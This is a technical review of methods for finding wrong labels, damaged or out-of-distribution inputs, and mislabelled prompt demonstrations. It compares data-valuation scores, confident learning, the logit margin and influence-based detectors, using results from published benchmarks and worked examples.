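LAVA's result is harder to explain, because Kessler and colleagues had found that its batched version detected wrong labels in CIFAR-10 well. Jiang and colleagues point to the default transport cost, which is designed to be sensitive to noise in the inputs. The embeddings may also matter, because Jiang and colleagues took theirs from a network trained on ImageNet, whereas the CIFAR-10 network released with LAVA had been trained on the correct labels of the images to be checked.

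Data-OOB had an advantage because it doesn't use a validation set. Most of the other methods had to measure small contributions on only 100 validation examples. Kwon and Zou, who devised Data-OOB, also co-authored the benchmark, but the code is public, so anyone can rerun the tests.

### Confident learning and the logit margin

Many other detectors compare each recorded label with a model's predictions and never estimate what the example contributes. Confident learning, the method best known from the Cleanlab package, works like this:

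1. Predict the class probabilities of each example by cross-validation, so that no model has trained on the examples it predicts.
2. For each class, take the examples with that label and average their predicted probabilities for it. The average is the threshold for the class.
3. Assign an example to a class if its predicted probability for that class is above the threshold. If it passes several thresholds, choose the most probable class.
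4. For each recorded label, count how many of these examples ended up in a different class, and scale the count up to the whole dataset.
5. Flag the estimated number of errors, starting with the examples whose recorded label has the lowest predicted probability.

The thresholds allow for a model that tends to give higher probabilities for some classes than for others. Suppose the average, which serves as the threshold, is 0.9 for pictures labelled "cat" and 0.6 for pictures labelled "dog". A picture labelled "cat" with a 0.65 probability of being a dog counts as a likely error because 0.65 is above the dog threshold, but a picture labelled "dog" with the same probability of being a cat does not, because 0.65 is below the cat threshold. If 800 of 1,000 pictures labelled "cat" pass a threshold, and 40 of the 800 are assigned to "dog", the estimated error rate is 5%. The method then flags 5%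 of all 1,000 pictures, which is 50.

The logit margin needs only one training run. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. For an example with logits $z$ and recorded label $\tilde y$, the margin is

$$L(z, \tilde y) = \max_{k \neq \tilde y} z_k - z_{\tilde y}$$

A positive margin means that the network gives some other class a higher probability than the recorded one. A network tends to learn the general pattern first and memorise wrong labels later, so the margin depends on when it is measured. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, therefore average the predicted probabilities over all epochs (passes through the training data) and compute the margin from the logarithms of the averages.

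Suppose a cat is labelled "dog", and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in three successive epochs. After the third epoch, the margin is $\ln(0.1/0.9)$, or about -2.2, and the label looks correct. The average probability of "dog" is 0.4, so the averaged margin is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, and the label looks suspicious.

Pickler and colleagues compared 25 variants of such detectors in 17 settings. In each setting they flagged as many examples as there were errors and reported the false negative rate, the share of errors missed. With this cutoff, precision, recall and F1 all equal one minus the false negative rate. If 20% of the labels were wrong, flagging examples at random would miss 80% of the errors.

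These are the results for the image datasets, apart from two settings with 50% random errors. The confident learning column gives the best of its three cross-validated forms, which differ in how they choose the examples to flag:

| Dataset | Type of error | Wrong labels | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 20% | 7% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Each class confused with one other | 20% | 6% | 23% |
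| CIFAR-100 | Random | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | Each class confused with one other | 20% | 18% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10N, less noisy version | Human | 9% | 23% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest version | Human | 40% | 13% | 17% |
| Clothing1M | Web labels | 38% | 28% | 38% |
| Food-101N | Web labels | 19% | 35% | 45% |

The averaged margin was near the top in nearly every setting, though not always the best detector. Confident learning was competitive on random errors but much weaker when each class was mislabelled as only one other class. It normally estimates how many examples to flag, so fixing that number might have put it at a disadvantage. To check this, Pickler and colleagues used confident learning's own estimate for both methods, and the averaged margin still missed fewer errors.

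Cross-validation, which confident learning traditionally uses to avoid scoring an example with a model that has memorised its label, did not reliably help. Pickler and colleagues suggest that this may be because each model trains on less data, or because the models may differ in how confident they are, which makes their scores hard to combine in one ranking. They did not test either explanation.

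In seven tabular datasets, each with 20% of its labels flipped at random, the averaged margin missed from 0.2% of the wrong labels (on a mushroom dataset) to 31% (on recordings of fetal heart rates). Because the share missed varied this much at the same error rate, an average over datasets is a poor predictor of the result on a new one.

### Errors that people and rules make

The last four rows of the table are the best guide to real use, because nobody planted those errors. The detector that missed 7% of random flips in CIFAR-10 missed 23% of the human errors in the less noisy version of CIFAR-10N. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the detector must flag exactly as many examples as there are errors, which leaves less room for false alarms when there are fewer errors. But Food-101N has nearly the same error rate as the random tests, and the detector missed 35% of its errors.

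In the part of Clothing1M with checked labels, one class has 1,185 wrong labels and only 149 correct ones. Most detectors did no better than guessing on that class, because a model trained on those labels learns the wrong meaning of the class. A Shapley-type score with a checked validation set could in principle do better, since it would measure each example against correct labels, but Pickler and colleagues didn't include one.

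Automatic labelling rules cause similar trouble. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, ran ten detectors on the 19 rule-labelled text and tabular datasets that Chibane and colleagues later reused. They trained about three million models to try many settings for each detector and for the final classifier.

In one test, George and colleagues corrected the labels of the 10% of examples that a detector ranked as most suspicious, then trained a new model. On most datasets, this gave a lower test loss than correcting a random 10%. The detector that did well most consistently was AGRA, which compares an example's gradient with the average gradient of a batch of other examples and treats a low or negative similarity as a sign of a wrong label. But the detectors' results overlapped so much that they don't single out any detector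 as clearly the best.

They then repeated the work on the same datasets with random errors. Cleaning usually helped less with the rule-made errors, and a detector's success on one kind of error did not clearly predict its success on the other. If that holds generally, the ranking in OpenDataVal, which is based only on random flips, may not apply to datasets with systematic errors.

The amount of noise may explain some of the difference in difficulty. George and colleagues gave each example a 30% chance of getting a label drawn at random from all the classes, including the correct one. With two classes, half of those draws leave the label unchanged, so only about 15% of labels were wrong. Fifteen of the 19 datasets have two classes, and on ten of those the rules got more than 15% of labels wrong.

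Chibane and colleagues improved four detectors by calibrating the models behind them before computing the scores, using only a small set of held-out examples. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. The detectors were confident learning's basic score, an averaged margin, the training loss, and an agreement score. When they removed suspicious examples and retrained, the test loss was significantly lower with calibration for all four.

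Most of the benefit of calibration probably comes from treating rare classes more fairly. Uncalibrated detectors removed a disproportionate share of examples from the smaller classes, and calibration corrected this. In a collection of text messages that was 90% legitimate, the five messages that an uncalibrated detector ranked most suspicious were all labelled "spam", and three of them really were spam. The calibrated detector's list included two phone offers that the labelling rules had wrongly marked as legitimate, which are much more useful for someone building a spam filter to find.

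Calibration began to help with a few dozen held-out examples, and the gains levelled off in the hundreds. Calibrating on examples with rule-made errors worked less well, but was not significantly worse than no calibration. Chibane and colleagues measured the final model's loss, not the share of errors found, so the size of any gain in detection accuracy is unknown.

Some biased label errors may be very hard to detect with a data value based on accuracy, because they can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, in *Fault Lines*, found that some models appear to perform stably when label errors are biased but become much less fair. With 30% biased noise in an unemployment dataset, the gap between groups in how often one neural network's positive predictions were right grew by 700%. They studied the damage from the errors and did not try to detect them.

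### Do Shapley-type scores beat the other detectors?

Few tests directly compare data values with other methods of finding wrong labels. OpenDataVal doesn't include confident learning or a logit margin. Pickler and colleagues don't include data values, and George and colleagues discuss the Shapley value but don't test it.

The two groups of methods overlap in places. George and colleagues tested TracIn, self-influence and the agreement score that Chibane and colleagues calibrated. The agreement score is essentially the same as Data-OOB, although Kwon and Zou used decision trees and these tests used other models. The tests therefore directly compared a score very close to Data-OOB with confident learning's basic score and an averaged margin, and none was clearly better than the others.

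Kwon and Zou's test on pairs of CIFAR-100 classes is still the most relevant direct comparison for the Shapley family. Beta(16,1) did slightly better than the confidence-based method on the three pairs with the most errors, but each pair is only a small two-class problem. No published test seems to compare a Shapley-type score with the averaged margin, or with confident learning on a large dataset with human errors.

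The 0.65 for Data-OOB on MiniBooNE should not be compared directly with the 0.93 implied by the averaged margin's 7% miss rate on CIFAR-10, because the experiments were too different. Pickler and colleagues trained networks on tens of thousands of images and set the cutoff from the true number of errors, while Jiang and colleagues used logistic regression on 1,000 examples and chose the cutoff by clustering.

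There is some evidence from medicine that examples with low Shapley values are more likely to have naturally occurring label errors. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) used the Shapley value to find low-quality data in a large set of chest X-rays. The study found more mislabelled images among the low-value examples than among the high-value ones. This finding doesn't show whether a detector that needs less computation would have found the same images.

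### Turning scores into flags

A score only ranks the examples, and somebody has to decide where to stop. These are the usual ways:

| Rule | What it flags | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | The lowest 10%, for example | The true share of errors is usually unknown |
| K-means | The lower of two clusters | It finds a lower cluster even if every label is correct |
| Zero | All negative values | Harmful examples can have positive values, and correct labels negative ones |
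| Estimated count | As many examples as confident learning predicts | The estimate depends on the model's probabilities |
| Planted errors | Examples that score like deliberately mislabelled ones | Real errors may not resemble the planted ones |
| Human review | Errors confirmed by a reviewer, working up from the lowest score | It takes time |

A bad guess at the share of wrong labels limits how well any detector can do. If someone flags 20% of a dataset in which 5% of the labels are wrong, at most a quarter of the flags can be right. If they flag 5% when 20% are wrong, they can find at most a quarter of the wrong labels.

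The planted-error method doesn't require guessing what share of the labels is wrong. It moves a random group of training examples into an invented extra class, so their labels are certainly wrong, and then flags any other examples with similar scores.

Another option is to try several cutoffs, train a model after each, and keep the cutoff whose model does best on a validation set. George and colleagues found that this works only if the validation labels are clean. When the validation set had the same rule-made errors as the training set, the best-scoring cutoff was usually the one that removed nothing. A model that had learned the rules' mistakes looked accurate on validation labels with the same mistakes, so removing the mislabelled training examples appeared to lower accuracy.

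George and colleagues doubt that this is a good use of clean labels. Someone who has them could train on them directly, or use them to help a model learn from the noisy labels. The same objection applies to Shapley-type scores, because computing them takes clean validation examples even before anyone chooses a cutoff.

Low error rates, which are common, also make detection difficult. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* applies confident learning to ten widely used image, text and audio datasets and estimates that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average. Kwon and Zou cite the same work for a rate of at least 6% in ImageNet. Most of the tests above used error rates of 10% or more.

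We can work out the effect for the averaged margin. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random errors, it found 92.8% of the errors. It flagged as many examples as there were errors, so its false alarms equalled its misses, and it wrongly flagged 1.8% of the correct labels. On Food-101N, it found 64.9% of the errors and flagged 8.0% of the correct labels. If those rates stayed the same at other error rates, a set of 1,000 examples would give:

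| Rates taken from | Wrong labels | Errors flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 200 (20%) | 186 | 14 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20 (2%) | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| Food-101N, web labels | 200 (20%) | 130 | 64 | 67% |
| Food-101N, web labels | 20 (2%) | 13 | 78 | 14% |

The rates wouldn't stay exactly the same. A model trained on cleaner labels should separate errors from correct labels somewhat better, and a stricter cutoff would raise precision but miss more errors. Still, the fall from 67% to 14% is too large for these effects to remove entirely.

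Whether 14% is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged examples. Automatic deletion would discard 78 correctly labelled examples to remove 13 errors. A human reviewer would check about seven examples for each error found, compared with 50 if they picked examples at random, so the detector would still save most of the work. The reviewer doesn't need to know the error rate in advance, because they can start with the most suspicious examples, track how many are wrong, and stop when finding another error takes more time than it is worth.

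## Does a low value reveal out-of-distribution data?

A low value is a much weaker sign of out-of-distribution data than of a wrong label. A mislabelled example pushes predictions the wrong way, so its value tends to fall below zero. An out-of-distribution example often changes no validation prediction, and its Shapley value is then zero. Redundant good examples also have values near zero, so the two are hard to tell apart. There is better evidence that low values reveal damaged inputs, such as noisy images, and most published tests use those instead of out-of-distribution data from another source.

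### Why foreign examples end up near zero

KNN-Shapley, as explained earlier, gives some credit even to a foreign example that lies farther from every validation example than the rest of the training set does. Its value is

$$\phi_{\text{far}} = \frac{q}{N}$$

where $q$ is the share of validation examples with the same label as the foreign one. This is never negative, whatever the label. With two balanced classes it is $0.5/N$. The values of all $N$ training examples add up to the utility of the full set, so if that utility is 0.9, the average value is $0.9/N$. A useless example therefore gets more than half the average. With ten balanced classes it would get $0.1/N$, which is further below the average but still positive.

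A batch of out-of-distribution examples is no easier to find than a single one. If they have random labels and all lie beyond the real data, the recursion gives each of them the same average value of $0.5/N$ in the two-class case.

A wrong label can lower an example's value much more than being out of distribution does. Suppose 1,000 training pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, form two tight, well-separated groups, and one of the cats is labelled "dog". With $K = 1$, the recursion gives each ordinary picture about $1/N$ and the mislabelled cat about $-5/N$. A picture of a truck, far from both groups, would get $0.5/N$. The mislabelled cat is therefore about $6/N$ below the ordinary pictures, while the truck is only about $0.5/N$ below them. In real data, the values of correct examples vary, and that variation can easily hide a gap of $0.5/N$.

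Wang and Jia's soft-label version shifts the values relative to zero but doesn't make the foreign example stand out. With $K = 1$, the farthest example gets $(q - 1/C)/N$, where $C$ is the number of classes. If the classes are balanced in both the training and validation sets, this is zero, and it stays zero for larger $K$. But when $K = 1$, every other value falls by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. With unbalanced classes, the sign depends on the label. If 90% of the validation examples belong to one of two classes, the same foreign example gets $0.4/N$ with the common label and $-0.4/N$ with the rare one.

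The calibrated version from Yang and colleagues gives a value of exactly zero to any example that is never among the nearest neighbours of a validation example. This applies to remote out-of-distribution examples, but it can also apply to good ones. Deleting everything at or below zero would therefore remove the out-of-distribution data along with any good examples valued at zero.

None of this is guaranteed for other models. For instance, a remote point can tilt the boundary of a logistic regression, which can harm the model and give the point a negative value. Data-OOB is different because it uses no validation set. The models should predict a foreign example's random label only about one time in $C$, so the example would score low, especially when there are many classes. However, if a group of similar foreign examples share the same label, the models could learn that label, and the examples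 would all score high.

### Damaged inputs are easier to find

The best-known evidence that low Shapley values indicate bad inputs is the white-noise experiment described earlier, in which the average value of the noisy images fell as the noise increased. Ghorbani and Zou retrained only the top layer of a pretrained image network and plotted the average difference in value between noisy and clean images. That average doesn't show how many noisy images someone would find by checking the lowest-valued ones first. The images were also still correctly labelled dogs and fish, so the experiment didn't test whether low values reveal images from an unrelated source.

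Jia and colleagues mention that, in their earlier work, noisy images tended to have lower Shapley values than clear ones, and training data tended to have higher values the closer its distribution was to that of the test data. These tendencies are consistent with the calculation above, in which a foreign example ranks somewhat below average but not near the bottom.

The OpenDataVal benchmark includes a broader test of damaged inputs. Jiang and colleagues added standard Gaussian noise to the features of 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the training examples and otherwise used the same procedure as for wrong labels. Their own summary of the two tests, compared with random values, is:

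| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy features |
|---|---|---|
| LAVA | No better | Much better |
| Data-OOB | Much better | Better |
| Shapley value, KNN-Shapley, Beta Shapley | Better | Better |
| DVRL | Better | No better |
| Leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf, average marginal effect, influence score, volume-based Shapley | No better | No better |

LAVA rose from the bottom group to first place here, probably helped by its noise-sensitive transport cost. Its scores varied a lot between datasets, though, so the choice of cost matters. Volume-based Shapley's failure is more surprising because it uses only the inputs. Noise spreads the inputs out, and this score increases with spread, so it may well have ranked some noisy examples too high.

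The three Shapley-type scores detected both kinds of fault, but a reviewer would have trouble telling from the score which kind an example had, and would have to look at the example itself. An example that LAVA ranks among the worst and Data-OOB ranks among the best might have a damaged input and a correct label, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test combinations of scores.

With stronger noise and more validation data, a distance-based method can do very well. Just and colleagues added strong white noise to 12,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave LAVA a validation set of 10,000. LAVA found all the noisy images within the first 15,000 inspected, where a perfect ranking would have needed 12,500. *KAIROS* (2025) presents another method that doesn't depend on a particular model and compares it with others using OpenDataVal's software. With faults in 20% of the training data and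 only 300 clean validation examples for most datasets, the method came first in six of eight tests of noisy features and wrong labels and second in the other two.

Some papers call noisy inputs "out of distribution", which makes the evidence on foreign data look stronger than it is. *GMValuator* (2023), a method for valuing the training data of image generators, has a test headed "Out of Distribution Detection". The test adds 100 digits with Gaussian noise to a set of handwritten digits. The noisy digits got low values, as intended.

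### Tests with foreign images

Few experiments deliberately add data from a different source. Just and colleagues came close with what they call irrelevant data. They removed one CIFAR-10 class from the list of labels and divided its images equally among the other nine classes. A deer might then be labelled "truck", with no correct label available.

LAVA's success depended on how different the two classes looked. When deer were mixed in with trucks, about 94% of the first 500 images inspected were deer. When cats were mixed in with dogs, the figure was about 45%. The text describes these numbers as the share of all misplaced images that were found, but 94% can't be right on that reading if the full dataset was used. Dividing 5,000 deer among nine classes puts about 556 in each, and 500 inspections could find at most 90% of them. Under either reading, both results are far better than random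 inspection, in which about 10% of the images would be misplaced.

These images are also mislabelled, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a foreign source. LAVA's distances may also have come from the network that had already learned the correct labels.

Myrtakis and colleagues mixed pictures of clothes from a separate dataset into a set of handwritten digits. They concluded that none of the influence-based signals they compared could detect such anomalies, although self-influence was effective for wrong labels. No published test seems to have used the Shapley value itself to look for examples added from another dataset. Ghorbani and Zou used web images of skin lesions that probably included unrelated pictures, but they didn't report how many of the low-valued images were unrelated. The claim that low Shapley values reveal foreign data therefore rests mainly on experiments with noise.

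### Finding a single bad entry

One entry in a table row can be out of range, such as an income recorded as -1, while others, such as age and education, are correct. A data value for the whole row reflects both the bad entry and the good ones, and deleting the row discards the good ones too.

Liu, Just and colleagues (2023), in *2D-Shapley*, extended the Shapley value to individual entries, or cells. Let $u(S, F)$ be the utility of a model trained on the rows $S$ and the columns $F$. Write $S^+$ for $S$ with row $i$ added, and $F^+$ for $F$ with column $j$ added. The marginal contribution of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is what the column adds with the row present, minus what it adds without the row:

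$$M_{ij} = \left[ u(S^+, F^+) - u(S^+, F) \right] - \left[ u(S, F^+) - u(S, F) \right]$$

Suppose a model trained on ten people's ages has an accuracy of 0.70, and adding an eleventh person raises it to 0.71. Adding everyone's income brings the ten-person model to 0.80 and the eleven-person model to 0.78. Income therefore raises accuracy by 0.10 without the eleventh person but only 0.07 with them, so the contribution of that person's income entry is -0.03. The 2D-Shapley value averages these contributions over all row and column subsets, giving equal weight to each combination of subset sizes.

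The four-part formula avoids training a model on a table with one cell missing. But it needs four utilities for each contribution, and there are far more subsets than in the ordinary case. Liu and colleagues therefore also offer a nearest-neighbour approximation called 2D-KNN.

Sun, Shen and Kwon (2024), in *2D-OOB*, adapted Data-OOB instead. They trained 1,000 decision trees, each on a random draw of rows and a random half of the columns. The score of a cell is

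$$\psi_{ij} = \frac{\sum_b \mathbb{1}[w_{bi} = 0,\; j \in S_b]\;\mathbb{1}[\hat f_b(x_i) = y_i]}{\sum_b \mathbb{1}[w_{bi} = 0,\; j \in S_b]}$$

where $S_b$ is the set of columns that tree $b$ used and $w_{bi}$ is the number of times row $i$ came up in its draw. In words, take the trees that didn't train on row $i$ but did use column $j$, and count how many predict the row's label. With 1,000 trees, that leaves about 180 votes per cell. If someone's income is wrong, the trees that use income will often get that person wrong, while those that ignore it will not.

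To test this, Sun and colleagues picked 20% of the rows in each of 12 datasets and replaced 20% of the cells in those rows with very unlikely values, so about 4% of all cells were bad. They inspected cells from the lowest score upward, plotted the share of bad cells found against the share of cells inspected, and measured the area under the curve. Random inspection gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give about 0.98. 2D-OOB averaged 0.83 and 2D-KNN averaged 0.67. Training 2D-OOB took seven seconds on average, compared with 27 minutes for 2D-KNN.

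Sun and colleagues also write that 2D-OOB found over 90% of the bad cells on every dataset after inspecting 30% of all cells. This seems inconsistent with the area of 0.72 on a credit-card dataset, because a curve of the usual shape that reached 90% so early would have an area of at least 0.80. Even if the 90% figure is right, only about one in eight inspected cells would be bad, three times the rate of a random search.

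They also added a distance-based term to the score to improve its performance on this test. Some of the success may therefore come from measuring how unusual the inputs are rather than how each cell affects prediction. The unlikely values were deliberately extreme, and a table of plausible values from the wrong hospital or country would be a harder test.

### Out of distribution relative to what?

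A data value measures an example only against the validation set. If the model will serve a group of patients but the validation set includes none of them, their records will look as useless as out-of-distribution data. If those records also lie farthest from the validation data, KNN-Shapley gives them the same $q/N$ it would give out-of-distribution records.

Ghorbani and Zou's work on adapting a model to new data shows how strongly the values depend on the target. They valued photographs for a classifier that guesses a person's gender. In the training set, 21% of the faces were female and 5% were black, while the target set represented each combination of sex and skin colour equally. Every training image with a negative value was of a man, and the top 20% of values all belonged to images of women. Photographs of men received negative values because there were too many of them for this target,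 not because they were out-of-distribution or faulty. If the validation set had contained few women, the images of women would have received much lower values, some of them possibly negative.

Ghorbani and Zou also valued whole sources of data. Using medical records from 22 centres in the UK Biobank, they trained a model to predict colon cancer and computed one value for each centre. Nottingham's value was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor in the full training set, where older people were more likely to develop the disease ($p = 1.5 \times 10^{-6}$). In Nottingham, however, the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly ($p = 0.14$). They suggest that Nottingham's data had a different distribution from the rest.

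That is a plausible use of data values, since a whole centre can have a measurable effect even when a single patient doesn't. But the evidence for the explanation is weak. The training set had 3,180 people, an average of about 145 per centre, and a real effect of age could easily fail to reach significance in a group that small. One negative value among 22 centres could also be chance. Even if Nottingham's patients are different, someone building a model for the whole country would have good reason to keep them.

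If the validation set contains no examples of a group, a low value doesn't show whether that group's data is wanted. It is therefore worth checking the validation set before treating a low-valued group as out-of-distribution.

### Judging a new input after training

New inputs have no data value, so detecting the ones a model was not trained to handle requires a different kind of score. Researchers have built many detectors for this task. One of the simplest flags an input if the model's highest class probability is low. Another uses the network's internal features to measure how far the input is from its nearest neighbours in the training set.

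*OpenOOD* (2022) is a benchmark for comparing out-of-distribution detectors. It distinguishes near shifts, where the new images show different kinds of object in a similar style, from far shifts, where the style is also clearly different. For example, colour photographs are a far shift for a network trained on handwritten digits.

Influence functions can also produce a score for a new input, even though they normally need a label. Fogel, Shapira and Feder (2020), in *Efficient Data-Dependent Learnability*, solved this by trying every label:

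1. Pretend that the new input is labelled "cat". Use an influence function to estimate the probability of "cat" that the model would give this input if it were added to the training set.
2. Do the same for every other label.
3. Add up the probabilities. They come from different hypothetical models, so they can add up to more than 1.

A familiar picture of a cat might get 0.99 when labelled "cat" and 0.02 when labelled "dog", for a total of 1.01. An unfamiliar picture might get 0.8 and 0.7, for a total of 1.5, because nothing in the training data contradicts either label. A high total therefore suggests the input is out of distribution.

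Fogel and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, then gave it 1,000 new digits and 1,000 pictures of clothes. The average total was 1.04 for the digits and 1.52 for the clothes. A version that needed less computation, taking one ordinary gradient step for each label, gave 1.01 and 1.35. These averages show that the score responds to out-of-distribution inputs, but not how many of them it would detect.

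Digits and clothes are also easy to tell apart. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, had already warned about tests that use only two datasets. If researchers tune and test a detector on the same kind of out-of-distribution image, they will overestimate how well it detects other kinds. When Shafaei and colleagues set the cutoff with one out-of-distribution dataset and tested it on another, accuracy fell, and many existing methods performed close to chance on larger, more realistic images.

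Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024), in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*, developed the idea of trying every label into a score called IF-COMP. For a new input $x$ it is

$$\Gamma(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\; \nabla \ell(x,y)^{\top} G^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x,y)$$

where $G$ is an approximation of the Hessian. This is self-influence averaged over the possible labels, with each label weighted by the model's probability for it. Ng and colleagues also make the probabilities less extreme before computing the score, because a very confident network leaves almost no room for an unlikely label.

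They compared IF-COMP with 20 dedicated detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives AUROC for IF-COMP and the two simple detectors described above:

| Detector | MNIST, near | MNIST, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-COMP | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.956 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
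| Highest class probability | 0.915 | 0.985 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

IF-COMP beat all 20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but ranked in the middle on CIFAR-100. It also gets slower as the number of classes grows, because it needs a separate calculation for each label. Processing one input took 0.016 seconds with ten classes and 0.19 seconds with 100.

Ng and colleagues also used IF-COMP to look for wrong labels in training data, adding a term for how badly the model fits the recorded label. With human labelling errors, the AUROC was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 but 0.495 on CIFAR-100, which is no better than guessing. IF-COMP still separated out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones fairly well on CIFAR-100.

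A newer influence method reportedly outperforms dedicated detectors on a wider range of data. *SG-OIF* (Rao, Jiang and Xu, 2025) estimates influence throughout training and gives less weight to estimates that have not settled. Its average AUROC over MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet was 0.891, compared with 0.869 for the nearest-neighbour detector, the best of 21 dedicated methods.

This comparison is doubtful for two reasons. The paper's formula scores training examples from their gradients, which require a label, and the main text doesn't explain what replaces the label for a new input. The columns of figures for the other detectors also look mislabelled. For the nearest-neighbour detector on MNIST, Rao and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.5 and an AUPR, which is based on precision and recall, of 96.7. Ng and colleagues report almost identical numbers, 96.52 and 96.66, as that detector's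 AUROC on near and far data. The figures for several other detectors match in the same way. If the columns are mislabelled, the average of 0.869 covers only near shifts, and it is unclear what kind of shift the 0.891 covers.

Another column in the same table lists 60.0 for SG-OIF and 77.1 for many of the other methods. This column is classification accuracy according to the text, but running time according to the caption. If it is accuracy, SG-OIF's improved detection came with a much worse classifier.

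Dedicated detectors have also continued to improve. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one that reshapes a network's internal features to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. It was the only one of 21 methods to rank in the top three on every dataset and network tested. No study seems to compare this detector directly with either influence method.

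Small differences in these rankings may not carry over to other networks. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models that shared one architecture but differed in how they were trained. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to a point, then got worse when more advanced training methods raised accuracy further. The best detector depended on the training method. IF-COMP's lead on CIFAR-10 was about two percentage points on the benchmark's standard networks, so someone with a differently trained network should test it again before relying on it.

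In real use, a detector also has to accept harmless changes. It should reject a sharp photograph of an unknown object, but it may need to accept a blurry photograph of a familiar one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added tests of this combined problem and found that it was a significant challenge for all the detectors covered. Neither Ng and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues report detection results for this problem.

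## Can the scores find mislabelled demonstrations in a prompt?

Data values rank mislabelled demonstrations lower than chance would, but there is little direct evidence for this. The main test used two old language models and ten wrong labels per dataset. Wrong demonstrations still lower the accuracy of models in use in late 2026, so a reliable detector would be useful. Nobody seems to have tested these scores on such models.

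### What changes when the examples sit in a prompt

A language model's parameters stay fixed when it learns a task from demonstrations, so an experimenter can measure the utility of a set of demonstrations without training the model. The experimenter puts the demonstrations in a prompt and checks the model's answers to questions from a development set (another name for the validation set).

Prompts have limited room and longer ones cost more to run, so most methods draw small sets of demonstrations from a larger pool. A demonstration's effect also depends on its position. *DETAIL* (2024) reports an experiment with 20 demonstrations, one of them mislabelled, in which the wrong label generally did more damage in the middle of the prompt than at the front or the back. A demonstration's value should therefore be an average over positions as well as subsets.

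A bigger difference is that the model already knows something about the task. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B eight demonstrations with either correct or reversed labels. The Shapley values of the eight must add up to the change from the empty prompt, so the accuracies tell us what their average value would be:

| Task | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Accuracy, eight correct | Accuracy, eight reversed | Average value if correct | Average value if reversed |
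|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 0.003 | -0.054 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 0.047 | 0.039 |

On the film reviews, the model already did well without demonstrations, so correct ones added little and wrong ones did great harm. On the question pairs, it did so badly without demonstrations that even eight wrong ones helped, perhaps by showing it what kind of answer to give. Those wrong demonstrations would have a positive average value, so a search for negative values could miss most of them.

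### DemoShapley and its rivals

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DemoShapley*, adapted truncated Monte Carlo, the usual way of estimating Shapley values, to prompts:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the development set with only the task instruction in the prompt.
2. Draw $K$ demonstrations at random from the pool and put them in a random order.
3. Add the first one to the prompt and measure accuracy again. The change is one sampled contribution for that demonstration.
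4. Add the next demonstration after it, record the change, and continue until all $K$ are in the prompt.
5. Update each demonstration's running average, ignoring any change smaller than a set threshold.
6. Draw again, and stop when the averages settle or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Beta-DemoShapley multiplies each change by the Beta Shapley weight for that place in the order, so the first few additions count for more.

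With a pool of 100 demonstrations and $K = 10$, for example, the method only samples subsets of up to nine others. It therefore doesn't estimate the Shapley value for the whole pool, but this matters little for detection because wrong labels are most harmful in small subsets.

The threshold is a bigger problem. Ordinary truncation counts a skipped contribution as zero, while the published pseudocode for DemoShapley leaves it out of the average. Suppose a demonstration lowers accuracy by 0.10 in one prompt out of ten and changes nothing in the other nine. Its average contribution is -0.01, but DemoShapley would give it -0.10, the same as a demonstration that lowers accuracy by 0.10 in every prompt.

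The method also adds each new demonstration at the end of the prompt, so it always measures a contribution in the last position, just before the question. Xie and colleagues write that random orders average out the effects of position, but these orders vary which demonstrations come before the new one, not the position in which it is measured. If the pattern in *DETAIL* is general, the last position is one of those where a wrong label does less damage.

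Two earlier scores use prompts of a fixed size. *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (Chang and Jia, 2022) proposed conditional accuracy, the average accuracy of the sampled prompts that contain a given demonstration. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (Nguyen and Wong, 2023) proposed prompt influence, which is that average minus the average accuracy of the prompts that don't contain the demonstration.

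The two are nearly the same score. Write $a_i$ for the conditional accuracy of demonstration $i$, $\bar a$ for the average accuracy of all $M$ prompts, and $N_i$ for the number of prompts containing $i$. Then the influence is

$$I_i = \frac{M}{M - N_i}\,(a_i - \bar a)$$

If every demonstration appears equally often, the fraction is the same for all of them and both scores give the same ranking.

Fixing the size of the prompt helps on tasks like the question pairs because every prompt then contains some demonstrations, so none of them scores higher merely for showing the model what an answer looks like. Influence compares a demonstration with the others that could have taken its place, so a mislabelled one should have a negative score if it is worse than average.

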